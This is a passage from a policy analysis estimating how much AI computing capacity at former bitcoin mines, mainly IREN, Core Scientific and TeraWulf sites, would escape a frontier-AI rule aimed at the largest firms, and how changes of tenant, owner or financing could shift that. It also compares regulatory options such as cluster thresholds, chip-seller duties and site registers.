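The 71% ownership figure also does not mean that the rule would supervise 71% of training. A startup can rent GPUs from Amazon as well as from CoreWeave. If Amazon's duties covered only the models Amazon trains, the rule would miss the startup's training run in Amazon's own data center, whether or not any bitcoin mines had been converted.

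### Estimating the remainder

The next question is how much converted mines add to the computing power outside the rule. The covered firms in this estimate are the five hyperscalers, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. The calculation has four steps:

1. List the AI capacity at converted miners' sites in H100-equivalents.
2. Remove everything that a covered firm owns or uses.
3. Separate the chips that neoclouds own from those that miners own.
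4. Keep only the blocks that one user could run together at one site and that are large enough for the training run in question.

Most figures in the table come from Epoch AI's estimates for individual sites. For IREN, 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)Q1 AI云收入环比暴增182% 200亿美元订单积压在手* (2026) reports 93 MW of IT capacity in operation at the end of September, up from 41 MW three months earlier. Horizon 1 accounts for 50 MW of the 93 MW. The other 43 MW would hold about 29,000 H100-equivalents if the chips were all H100s and about 48,000 if they were all newer B200s. The Rockdale figure is especially rough because it multiplies AMD's 25 MW by Helios's computing capacity per megawatt.

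| Block in operation, autumn 2026 | H100-equivalents | Chip owner | Outside the rule, low estimate | Outside the rule, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific, Denton | 253,000 | CoreWeave | 0 | 253,000 |
| Galaxy, Helios | 160,000 | CoreWeave | 0 | 160,000 |
| Core Scientific, Marble | 77,000 | CoreWeave | 0 | 77,000 |
| TeraWulf, Lake Mariner, first two buildings | 70,000 | Core42 | 70,000 | 70,000 |
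| TeraWulf, Lake Mariner, third building | 60,000 | Unclear; Fluidstack is the tenant | 0 | 60,000 |
| IREN, Horizon 1 | 55,000 | IREN | 0 | 0 |
| Riot, Rockdale, first 25 MW | 30,000 | Unclear; AMD is the tenant | 0 | 30,000 |
| IREN, other GPUs | 29,000–48,000 | IREN | 29,000 | 48,000 |
| Total | About 740,000 | | About 100,000 | About 700,000 |

The low estimate assumes that covered firms use all of CoreWeave's chips, Fluidstack's building and AMD's hall, and the high estimate assumes that they use none of these. If Microsoft used two-thirds of CoreWeave's chips at these sites, in line with its share of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue, the high estimate would fall to about 370,000. OpenAI and Meta are also large CoreWeave customers, so the true figure is probably between the two estimates and closer to the low one.

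The list omits CoreWeave's chips at Ellendale and at three more of Core Scientific's sites. Including them would raise the high estimate but not the low one. The low estimate could be too high, because Core42 may rent its chips to a covered firm. Even the high estimate is only 3.5% of the chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and the world total has grown since then.

Miners own only 29,000 to 48,000 of the H100-equivalents that the rule would miss, all of them IREN's. (Bitdeer's fleet is much smaller.) Neoclouds own most or all of the rest. Uncertainty about CoreWeave's customers accounts for more than four-fifths of the gap between the low and high estimates of the total.

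The last step depends heavily on the size of the run:

- For 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, only Core42's block qualifies in the low estimate. In the high estimate, Denton, Helios, Marble and Fluidstack's building qualify as well, for a total of five. IREN's other GPUs may reach 37,000 in total, but IREN has divided them among several customers.
- For a run as large as Grok 4 in the same time, no block qualifies in the low estimate and only Denton does in the high one.
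- For a run on the trend line for late 2026, which would need about 1.9 million, no converted site is anywhere near large enough.

Epoch AI's margin of error for a single site is a factor of 1.5, which would put Core42's block of chips between about 47,000 and 105,000. Anywhere in that range, the block would still pass the 10^26 test at 35% of peak performance, provided the network connects the two buildings well enough. Core42's Emirati parent, G42, has developed its own language models, so a rule that listed only American companies would miss an owner with both the chips and some experience training models.

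The amount of computing power outside the rule could grow quickly from 2027, mainly because no one outside the deals knows who will use several large blocks of data-center capacity. At Helios's ratio of H100-equivalents per megawatt, the 530 MW that AMD has leased or backed at Core Scientific's sites and the second half of Hut 8's Beacon Point campus would together hold about a million H100-equivalents. Many of the users may be OpenAI, Anthropic or a hyperscaler, which the rule would cover.

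A rule limited to the largest firms could miss Nvidia, which develops the Nemotron family of language models but isn't a hyperscaler and rarely appears on lists of leading developers. If the rule named firms, its drafters would have to decide whether to include Nvidia. According to IREN (2026), Nvidia will use the roughly 60 MW of refitted halls at Childress for its own AI and research work. IREN (2026) reported later in May that it bought the equipment from Dell for about $1.6 billion. At the roughly $70,000 per GPU that IREN paid in March, that would buy about 23,000 GPUs, or 19,000 if prices had risen by a fifth. Either number is enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days if the GPUs in the air-cooled halls reach 35% of peak performance.

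### What happened to IREN's unsold GPUs

IREN's records give some idea of how quickly a former bitcoin miner finds users for its unsold chips, which an estimate for one autumn can't show. In March 2026 IREN ordered more than 50,000 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs for air-cooled halls at Mackenzie in British Columbia and Childress in Texas, according to IREN (2026). At about 2.3 H100-equivalents each, they would amount to around 115,000 H100-equivalents. In late May the company still described its revenue target as "not fully contracted", and this order was apparently most of what it had left to sell. So for a few months IREN had a large cluster's worth of chips on order and no known user for most of them.

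IREN appears to have sold essentially the entire block of chips in about six months. On July 20, IREN (2026) announced $2.8 billion of new contracts and said that customers had signed for about 85% of its revenue target for capacity due by the end of the year. By November the whole target was under contract, according to Boursorama's *IREN dépasse les attentes grâce à la forte croissance de son cloud*.

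IREN's order backlog supports this. 金融界 reports that in November, AI developers, frontier labs and resale partners accounted for $7.2 billion of the backlog, and Microsoft and Nvidia for the remaining $13 billion or so. IREN's contracts last about four years on average, so the $7.2 billion equals about $1.8 billion a year. In May, IREN had expected the same annual amount from all its planned GPUs in British Columbia and Childress outside the Microsoft and Nvidia contracts. The match is partly luck, since prices rose in the meantime, but it makes a large unsold block of GPUs unlikely.

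IREN doesn't publish the number of GPUs each buyer took. The buyers it has named since July include Cohere, which trains its own language models, and the robotics company Figure AI. Together AI, Fireworks AI and Fluidstack supply computing or hosted models to other companies, so a sale to one of them doesn't identify the final user.

IREN's backlog helps narrow down which frontier lab is its unnamed customer. Microsoft and Nvidia account for all of the about $13 billion in orders from customers with investment-grade credit. The lab is therefore very unlikely to be part of Google, Meta or Amazon, which also have investment-grade credit. It could be OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceXAI, all of which the rule would cover, or a younger company, which the rule might not cover.

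A single run could use the whole order only by linking Mackenzie, in British Columbia, with the site in West Texas. The financing gives a rough estimate of Mackenzie's share. In August, IREN raised $2.4 billion for the Mackenzie expansion, enough to cover 90% of the cost of its GPUs, which implies that they cost almost $2.7 billion in total. That would buy about 38,000 GPUs at March's price, or 32,000 at a price one-fifth higher. Mackenzie would then hold between 73,000 and 88,000 H100-equivalents, enough for about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. A customer would need roughly half of them to reach 10^26 FLOP in that time.

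IREN sold to many customers, so it is less likely that a single customer has half of Mackenzie. But nothing published rules it out, and a frontier lab is the kind of customer that would want that much. The Mackenzie expansion was running late, so no one could have used it for a large run by the start of December 2026.

### CoreWeave, Crusoe and Nscale as precedents

A low estimate for 2026 could still be misleading, because small firms can grow quickly. Three of today's large AI operators have roots in crypto mining, and all three were small or didn't exist a few years ago.

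A regulator who listed the largest firms in 2022 would have had no reason to include CoreWeave. The company began in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto, which mined ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. The founders could rent its GPUs to other customers, and they renamed the company in 2019 as they moved into cloud computing. At the end of 2022 it had only 17,000 GPUs drawing 10 MW, many of them graphics cards rather than large AI chips. It had 53,000 a year later and 250,000 at the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that it owned about 520,000 at the end of 2025, including some it hadn't yet installed. That probably made it the sixth-largest owner of Nvidia computing power, after the five hyperscalers.

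Crusoe's route was closer to that of the converted miners. From 2018 it mined bitcoin at oil fields, with generators that ran on natural gas the producers would otherwise have burned off. Its experience generating power and building data centers in remote places carried over to AI. It started a GPU cloud, became the developer of the Abilene campus that Oracle operates for OpenAI, and sold its mining business in 2025. At Abilene, Crusoe supplies the buildings and Oracle supplies the chips.

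Nscale was the AI business of Arkon Energy, a bitcoin mining company, until Arkon separated it in 2024. Its first site was a hydro-powered data center in Norway. Microsoft has since become a major customer, including for the 104,000 GPUs planned at Ionic Digital's former mine in Texas. In November 2026, IBTimes AU cited a Bloomberg report that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of data-center projects with the neoclouds Nscale, IREN and Nebius. Operators like these depend heavily on a few customers, so it is expensive for them to use the hardware for a project of their own.

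There is no public evidence that any of the three has trained a frontier model. This is most notable for CoreWeave, which had plenty of chips. It owned an estimated 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while SpaceXAI, which trained Grok 4 that year, was using about 615,000. But CoreWeave had promised its chips to customers and had never built a research team to match SpaceXAI's. SpaceXAI now also rents some of its computing to Anthropic and Google.

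These cases show that a miner can become one of the world's larger chip owners within about three years, so a fixed list of the largest owners will go out of date quickly. A miner training its own frontier model would be new, and the more likely risk is that a former miner supplies the chips to a developer outside the rule. These three successful companies are a biased sample, since mining firms that tried AI and stayed small attract much less attention.

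IREN's growth so far resembles CoreWeave's. IREN went from about 3 MW of AI capacity in its own buildings in mid-2025 to 93 MW in September 2026, and plans about 300 MW by early 2027. CoreWeave went from 70 MW to 360 MW during 2024. IREN has to raise a lot more money to keep growing like this, and a fall in demand for GPUs could stop its growth.

### Five ways to decide who is covered

Much of the debate about regulating AI through its hardware goes back to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that AI chips are a practical point for regulation because only a few companies make them, and because officials can detect large clusters, count the chips and deny them to people who break the rules. That argument is compatible with imposing duties at several points between the chip factory and the finished model.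 The table compares five ways to set a rule's scope, using the sites and companies discussed above.

| Who has the duty | What it would catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Named hyperscalers and developers | Models trained by about eight to ten companies, wherever they rent | Few filings, but officials must keep revising the list |
| Anyone with a cluster above a set size | Denton and Helios at the 2023 order's threshold; all five blocks in the high estimate at 37,000 H100-equivalents | More companies file, including many that never train a frontier model |
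| Chip sellers | The first buyer of nearly every large block, including IREN | Sellers and server makers must trace orders and disclose customers |
| Cloud providers | Large customers of CoreWeave, Core42 and IREN | Dozens of neoclouds need systems for checking customers and usage |
| Site owners | Every large converted mine, whoever owns the chips | Landlords reveal tenants they have promised to keep confidential |

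A list of named firms is the simplest to enforce, and on the low estimate it misses little today, but it may not include the next important developer. SpaceXAI's predecessor, xAI, didn't exist before 2023. A rule could instead describe the firms it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, favor triggers based on the company, such as its spending on AI research and development. A spending test would cover a well-funded startup with no revenue, which the $500 million revenue floors in the state laws don't. Legislators would have to set the spending threshold below the cost of renting chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which is about $160 million.

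A cluster threshold doesn't depend on reputation, but it measures what a company could do rather than what it is doing. Since the five leading developers use at most about half of the world's AI computing, many large clusters must be recommending videos, answering users' questions or running smaller models. Their owners would object, with some reason, to reporting on work that poses no unusual risk. But a report of a cluster's location, size and operator is short, and Commerce expected no more than 15 companies to report under its 2024 proposal.

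The lower threshold would give regulators more clusters to oversee. All the chips sold by the end of 2025 could have filled about 200 clusters at the 2023 order's threshold of roughly 101,000 H100-equivalents, or 540 at 37,000. The real totals would be well below these maximums, and a single company may own many clusters. An owner might also split a cluster into pieces that each fall below the threshold. Regulators can respond by counting a company's connected machines together, although training methods that need little communication between machines make it harder to decide which ones form a single cluster.

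Chip sellers would be easier to supervise than chip owners because there are few of them. Nvidia's records would have shown IREN's order for 50,000 GPUs months before the chips were due to start running. But a sales record is out of date as soon as the buyer rents out or resells the chips. Chips also often pass through server makers before reaching their final owner. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, apparently mostly through server makers and small cloud companies.

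This objection is serious for export controls but weaker for converted mines. A listed American company has investors, lenders and a fixed address, and it has little to gain by hiding chips it advertises to customers. Sales records would give regulators a good first list of owners, whom they could then ask for the names of users. The November 2026 export rule already makes suppliers ask who will use chips in some foreign data centers, so sellers would have some experience collecting this information.

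Duties on cloud providers come closest to addressing the gap in the estimate, since most of the uncertainty is about who rents CoreWeave's chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that computing providers secure their systems, keep records, verify what large customers are doing and help enforce the rules. A provider could apply these measures to customers too new or obscure for a regulator to have heard of.

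Cloud companies and their customers object that such a duty would make suppliers inspect confidential work, and that a provider of bare-metal servers can't see the work anyway. Heim and colleagues answer that providers can do a lot with information they already hold for billing. CoreWeave or IREN could report a customer who bought enough GPU-hours for a run of 10^26 FLOP within a few months, without opening the customer's files. The regulator would then ask the customer what it was training.

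The reply is good but incomplete. A customer that uses many GPUs may be serving a popular chatbot rather than training a model, so some reports would be false alarms. A customer could also split a training run among several providers, each of which would see only part of it. If IREN rents GPUs to Fluidstack and Fluidstack rents them to a startup, IREN can report only Fluidstack, so resellers would have to report their own customers. The rule would also need a separate provision for companies that train on their own chips, as SpaceXAI does and IREN could.

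Registration by site owners would apply most directly to the converted miners. A landlord would report the site's location and IT capacity, the tenant's legal name and the generation of chips that the building can power. The landlord already has this information, so the paperwork would be light. The register would include sites such as Beacon Point, where outsiders can't tell who owns the chips.

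The register could only tell officials whom to ask, because a landlord usually doesn't know who trains what, and a megawatt threshold soon goes out of date as chips improve. Officials often lack even that information, and few data-center firms answered when the Texas utility commission sent them questions before the state's audit. A regulator could address landlords' concern about confidential tenants by leaving the tenants' names out of the public version.

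## Tracking changes of tenant, owner and use

The estimate of what a targeted rule would miss applies only to autumn 2026. It excludes the roughly 55,000 H100-equivalents in IREN's Horizon 1 because Microsoft rents the hall. If a startup replaced Microsoft as tenant, the same chips would fall outside the rule. A merger or sale can also put a site under new control, and a tenant can pass its computing to someone else while all existing contracts stay in force.

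### Leases that outlast the chips

Leases at converted mines run for 12 to 20 years, while contracts for computing are much shorter. IREN's computing contracts average about four years. Ehsan (2026) reports in *IREN Says New AI Cloud Customers Are Prepaying 90% of the Chips* that IREN also signed a short-term deal in the autumn at more than $40 million per megawatt a year.

The working life of the chips falls somewhere in between. Cloud companies commonly spread the cost of a GPU over five or six years in their accounts, but older chips can still bring in revenue. IREN signed new contracts for its H100s, a model Nvidia launched in 2022, at double the previous price. That increase reflects the 2026 chip shortage and may not last, but it means chips needn't be scrapped when a customer leaves.

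A 15-year lease could therefore cover three generations of chips and several users. Some large companies are also committed to a site for much less than 15 years. Nvidia guarantees only the first five years of rent at Ionic Digital's former mine in Ward County, Texas, and Google's duty to take over three of Fluidstack's leases lasts six years. Microsoft's contract with IREN has an average term of five years. Since most of these halls open in 2026 or 2027, several large companies could leave in the early 2030s without breaking any agreement.

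By then IREN would own the chips in all four Horizon halls, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s if they all still worked. Running at 35% of peak performance, they could perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. That total would be well above the thresholds in today's laws, but probably far behind the frontier at that time.

### When a tenant stops paying

A tenant has already defaulted at a bitcoin mine, although its machines were mining ASICs rather than AI servers. Celsius, a crypto lender with a mining business, kept tens of thousands of machines at Core Scientific's sites. After filing for bankruptcy in July 2022, Celsius refused to pay Core Scientific's higher power charges. Core Scientific, by then also in bankruptcy, switched the machines off in January 2023. The two companies settled that year, and Celsius took over the Ward County site, which later passed to Ionic.

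If a colocation tenant defaults, the tenant or its lenders keep the chips and the landlord gets back an empty hall. A new tenant would have to bring its own chips. Ehsan reports that IREN agreed to buy about $5.8 billion of GPUs and related equipment for Microsoft's 200 MW, or about $29 million per megawatt. Few companies except the largest can pay that for a whole campus, so a sudden transfer to an unknown developer is less likely. At IREN, however, the chips stay in place when a customer leaves, so another customer could be using them within weeks.

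If a tenant goes bankrupt, the landlord may not get to choose the next one. US bankruptcy law lets the bankrupt tenant transfer its lease, usually even if the lease forbids this, as long as someone pays the arrears and the new tenant can show that it will meet the terms. The bankrupt tenant generally has 120 days to decide whether to keep the lease, and the court can add another 90. If the tenant rejects the lease, the landlord can look for a new one, but the law limits the landlord's claim for future rent to between one and three years' worth.

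A credit backstop protects the landlord from much of that loss, because the landlord can usually collect the rent from the guarantor. It also affects who uses the site next, since a guarantor paying for an empty hall has a strong reason to use it or find a replacement tenant. If Google takes over one of Fluidstack's leases, the site passes to a company that a targeted rule would cover. The same would be true if Nscale failed and Microsoft used its right to take over the Ward County lease. AMD's backstop for the unnamed neocloud at Core Scientific's sites is less reassuring, because AMD could offer the space to any customer for its chips.

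A lender with a step-in right can take the borrower's place in a contract, pay what is overdue and appoint another operator. It may also have a claim on the GPUs that lets it sell them. The lender mainly wants its money back and has no reason to prefer a buyer that regulators already know.

No AI tenant is publicly known to have defaulted at a converted mine yet, but the leases depend on young companies surviving for a long time. 聯合新聞網's *微軟砸數百億美元捧紅新雲端 如今退出部分建案 轉向擴建自家資料中心*, a Taiwanese news report, cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that 80% of neoclouds will merge or shut down by the end of 2030.

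### IREN and Microsoft in November 2026

On November 5, IREN moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualized revenue from the end of 2026 to January or February 2027, partly because Microsoft had asked for network changes at Childress. IREN said the changes carried no financial penalty, according to CNA's *AI data center firm IREN delays Microsoft AI deliveries*.

Bloomberg reported the same day that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of neocloud projects. According to Mehraj's summary for Reuters, *Microsoft tightens oversight of neocloud data center projects, Bloomberg News reports*, Microsoft was stepping away from projects it considered risky and debating whether to sign more neocloud deals. Microsoft told Reuters only that it combines its own data centers with leased ones and outside partners.

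According to 聯合新聞網's version of the Bloomberg story, Bloomberg's sources attributed the delay to problems with the optical cabling between the servers, and the campus had already had a generator fire in April and late hardware in August. IREN's co-chief executive Daniel Roberts said that Microsoft had asked for the change and that making it showed IREN's flexibility. Both accounts may be partly true. The absence of a penalty favors IREN's account, because a supplier that caused a delay would normally owe something, but IREN is also the source of that detail.

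It is also unclear which halls the change affects. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Microsoft* (2026), a Greek report, describes the upgrade as delaying the capacity delivered in August, which would mean Horizon 1 was not fully in use either. IREN recorded revenue from Horizon 1 in the September quarter, but a customer can pay for a hall it isn't using.

IREN redesigned the Horizon halls so that they could be networked into 100 MW "superclusters" (IREN, 2025). Each would hold about 110,000 H100-equivalents and could perform roughly 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If Microsoft released a finished pair of halls, the next user would get a cluster already networked for large training runs.

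Microsoft has good reason to stay, however, because it would struggle to replace the halls at the price it pays now. It pays IREN about $9.5 million a year per megawatt, chips included. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter that compared IREN's filings with its press releases, reports that IREN's finance chief put the price of five-year contracts in the September quarter at about $17 million. IREN's newest five-year contract is priced at $22 million. Newer, more expensive chips account for some of the difference, and IREN bases the per-megawatt figures on its own assumptions about power use.

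Leaving early could also cost Microsoft its prepayment of about $1.9 billion, which it gets back only as credits against its fees after the 24th month.

For the next few years, Microsoft seems more likely to resell IREN's computing to its own cloud customers than to abandon it. Future contracts between the two companies are less certain. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports that Microsoft was reviewing which neoclouds to stop using but had not decided, and names IREN among Microsoft's suppliers. If Microsoft withdraws, other large firms may take its place, since 聯合新聞網 reports that Anthropic and Google have been buying more from neoclouds.

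### The $6 billion still to be raised

IREN's financing may affect who uses its chips before any decision by Microsoft does. Cash, committed loans and customer prepayments covered $9 billion of the $15 billion it planned to spend by June 2027, and the other $6 billion depended on market conditions. Its net debt had risen from $216 million to $4.43 billion in one quarter.

Selling new shares had become a very expensive way to fill the gap. *IREN Aktie*, a German market commentary, put the company's market value at about $5.3 billion on November 24, so raising $6 billion at that share price would have more than doubled the number of shares. IREN (2026) announced in May that Nvidia had a five-year right to invest up to $2.1 billion at $70 a share. With the shares trading below $13, Nvidia had no financial reason to use it.

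Companies can borrow, but the terms depend on the customer. IREN paid 6% on a $3.6 billion loan for the Microsoft contract and 9% on $2.4 billion borrowed for its Mackenzie expansion, which serves customers with weaker credit. Some lenders avoid the business. The price fall on November 24 followed a remark by the head of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a server maker, that its finance arm had not lent to neoclouds.

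Customers are the other source of money. In November, IREN announced a contract under which the customer will prepay about 90% of the cost of the GPUs. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Microsoft's prepayment, measured the same way, is about 33%. Ehsan quotes Roberts as saying lower-credit customers "tend to go hand in hand with higher pre-payments." A shortage of capital could therefore push IREN toward young AI companies with cash but no credit rating, the kind of customer a rule for the largest firms is most likely to miss. Anthropic or OpenAI could also fit that description.

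IREN has also disclosed less about each new customer. Cape Fear Advisors compared five of its announcements. For the Microsoft contract in November 2025, IREN filed the customer's name, the contract value and the capacity in megawatts with the securities regulator. In May 2026 IREN named Nvidia in a press release and gave the contract's value and maximum size. In July it gave only a combined value for several contracts and left one AI developer unnamed, and in August it announced a contract with a frontier lab without giving the lab's name or the contract's value. The November release for the 90% prepayment gave no customer name, contract value or capacity.

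If the $6 billion doesn't arrive, IREN could delay its 2027 halls or lease them as powered space to tenants who bring their own chips. IREN (2026) lists "potential colocation services" among the markets it might enter. If it leased the halls this way, IREN would know less about the computing at its sites than it does as the chip owner. The halls planned for 2026 are less at risk, because IREN says it has already funded its 2026 target.

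### Capacity that Microsoft turned down

In Texas, Figure AI, a company outside the likely scope of a targeted rule, has already taken computing capacity that Microsoft declined. Microsoft agreed in late 2025 to take about 240 MW from Nscale at the former mine in Ward County, with an option to more than double that amount. It did not take up the option because the site still lacked approval for its grid connection, according to Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft Reportedly Steps Back From Renewing Data Center Contract With Nvidia-Backed Nscale*. 聯合新聞網 reports that Figure AI, which builds humanoid robots and trains the models that run them, later took some of the capacity that Microsoft declined.

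Nscale agreed to supply Figure with at least $3.5 billion of computing and took a stake in the company (Dina, 2026, *Nscale Figure deal*). Neither company appears to have confirmed that the chips will be in Ward County, and Nscale has another site in Texas.

No working cluster changed hands, because Microsoft gave up only a right to future capacity and kept its original 240 MW. Figure's models control robots, so the chips are unlikely to be used for a general-purpose frontier model. But the case shows that outsiders may not learn of such a change for weeks. Microsoft decided before Nscale filed its share prospectus in September, and Bloomberg reported the decision in November, at least five weeks later.

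### When the site or the company is sold

CoreWeave's failed bid for Core Scientific would have changed the owner of several converted mines without changing who used them. In July 2025 CoreWeave offered 0.1235 of its own shares, then worth $20.40, for each Core Scientific share. It expected the purchase to save it more than $10 billion in rent over 12 years. Because the ratio was fixed, the offer lost value as CoreWeave's shares fell. Two Seas Capital, a large Core Scientific shareholder, campaigned against the price, and on October 30 the merger failed to win enough votes.

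If the merger had gone through, CoreWeave would have been both landlord and chip owner at Denton, Marble and the other sites. A regulator could have questioned one company about the power, the buildings and the machines, but it would have lost the landlord as a separate source of information. A register kept by site owners works partly because the landlord can report a tenant that doesn't report itself. CoreWeave would have been reporting on itself, and it could have moved customers between halls without a separate landlord noticing.

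The vote left Core Scientific free to sign other tenants. Its July 2026 deal with AMD added the chipmaker, an unnamed neocloud and their future customers to the companies involved at its sites.

IREN's low share price could attract a bidder too. At the late-November price, the company was worth about $10 billion including net debt. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on equipment, buildings and finance leases in one recent quarter. A targeted rule would cover IREN's chips if Microsoft bought the company, but might not if a neocloud or an investment fund did. These figures suggest only that Microsoft could afford IREN, and IREN's existing contracts would still limit what a new owner could do with the chips.

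### Foreign buyers and tenants

The US government has forced the sale of one bitcoin mine on national security grounds. MineOne, a company with majority Chinese ownership, bought land in Cheyenne, Wyoming, in June 2022 and built a mine there. The site was within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base, which operates nuclear missiles. On May 13, 2024, President Biden ordered MineOne to remove its equipment within 90 days and sell the land within 120.

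The order followed a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury. MineOne had not told the committee about the purchase, and officials began looking into it after a tip from the public. Biden's order cited the risk of surveillance from foreign-made equipment so close to the base. The order was unrelated to AI and came nearly two years after the purchase.

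The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can review a foreign takeover of any US business, so it could examine a foreign bid for Core Scientific or Riot. It can also review purchases and long leases of land near listed military sites, within one mile of some and up to 100 miles from others. The parties to these land deals don't have to notify the committee. The rules exempt qualifying investors from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, which could help IREN, an Australian company.

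In his February 2025 investment policy, President Trump promised tighter limits on Chinese investment in American technology and infrastructure, and faster reviews of investment from allies. He also sought more authority over "greenfield" projects, where a foreign company builds a new business instead of buying one. CFIUS has little power over those projects unless the land is near a sensitive site.

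Foreign tenants already lease space at converted mines, as Core42 does at Lake Mariner. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so the lack of a public record doesn't show whether CFIUS reviewed Core42's lease.

A foreign customer that only rents computing time is even less likely to face a review, because it acquires neither a company nor any rights over land. Texas's Senate Bill 17, in force since September 2025, bars many companies based in or controlled from China, Iran, North Korea or Russia from buying land or leasing it for a year or more, but it doesn't cover cloud contracts, because they aren't interests in land. A Chinese company that couldn't lease a hall at Childress might therefore still be legally able to rent the GPUs in it, though there is no public evidence that a Chinese developer has rented chips at a converted mine in Texas.

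### New uses for chips already in place

CoreWeave and several of IREN's customers already rent computing out to others. A lease may require the landlord's consent before a tenant sublets the building, but selling computing time isn't subletting in the ordinary sense, so the user of the computers can change overnight without a new lease.

A miner can also start its own cloud, as IREN has done. This would be a larger change for TeraWulf or Riot, because they would need billions of dollars for chips and their tenants have already reserved much of their space. Early signs would be GPU orders, loans secured by those GPUs and job ads for people who run clusters. A miner training its own frontier model is still only a possibility.

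Sales of used GPUs are harder to track. When a tenant upgrades a hall, the old chips may go to a reseller, a smaller cloud company or another mine with spare power. No large sale from a converted mine is publicly known, and owners had little reason to sell in late 2026 because H100 rents were rising. If rents fell or many neoclouds failed, many chips could reach the market at once, at prices a startup could afford.

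Public records show changes of ownership much better than changes of use. Listed companies must report the early end of an important contract on a form 8-K, but not its expiry on the agreed date, so Microsoft's departure from Childress in the early 2030s might not produce a filing. The delays below are typical for US-listed companies. A private company may disclose none of these events.

| Event | Where to look | Usual delay |
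|---|---|---|
| Important contract signed, changed or ended early | 8-K of the site owner or tenant | Four business days |
| Hall delivered late, or a tenant behind on rent | Quarterly or annual report and earnings call | One to five months |
| Tenant or site owner files for bankruptcy | Court docket | A day or two |
| Lender takes a claim over the chips | Financing statement in a state's register of secured loans | Days to weeks |
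| Default lets a lender demand early repayment of a large loan | Borrower's 8-K | Four business days |
| Companies agree to merge | 8-K, followed by documents for the shareholder vote | Up to four business days |
| Investor seeking influence passes 5% of the shares | Schedule 13D, a filing with the securities regulator | Five business days |
| Foreign company buys or leases a site | County land records; CFIUS normally publishes nothing | Weeks for the land record; nearly two years for the MineOne order |
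| Customer declines an option for more capacity | Supplier's share prospectus or press reports | Weeks to months |
| Chips rented to a new customer | Chip owner's earnings release, often without the name | One to five months, if at all |
| Tenant passes computing to another user | New user's announcement or press reports | Months, or never |
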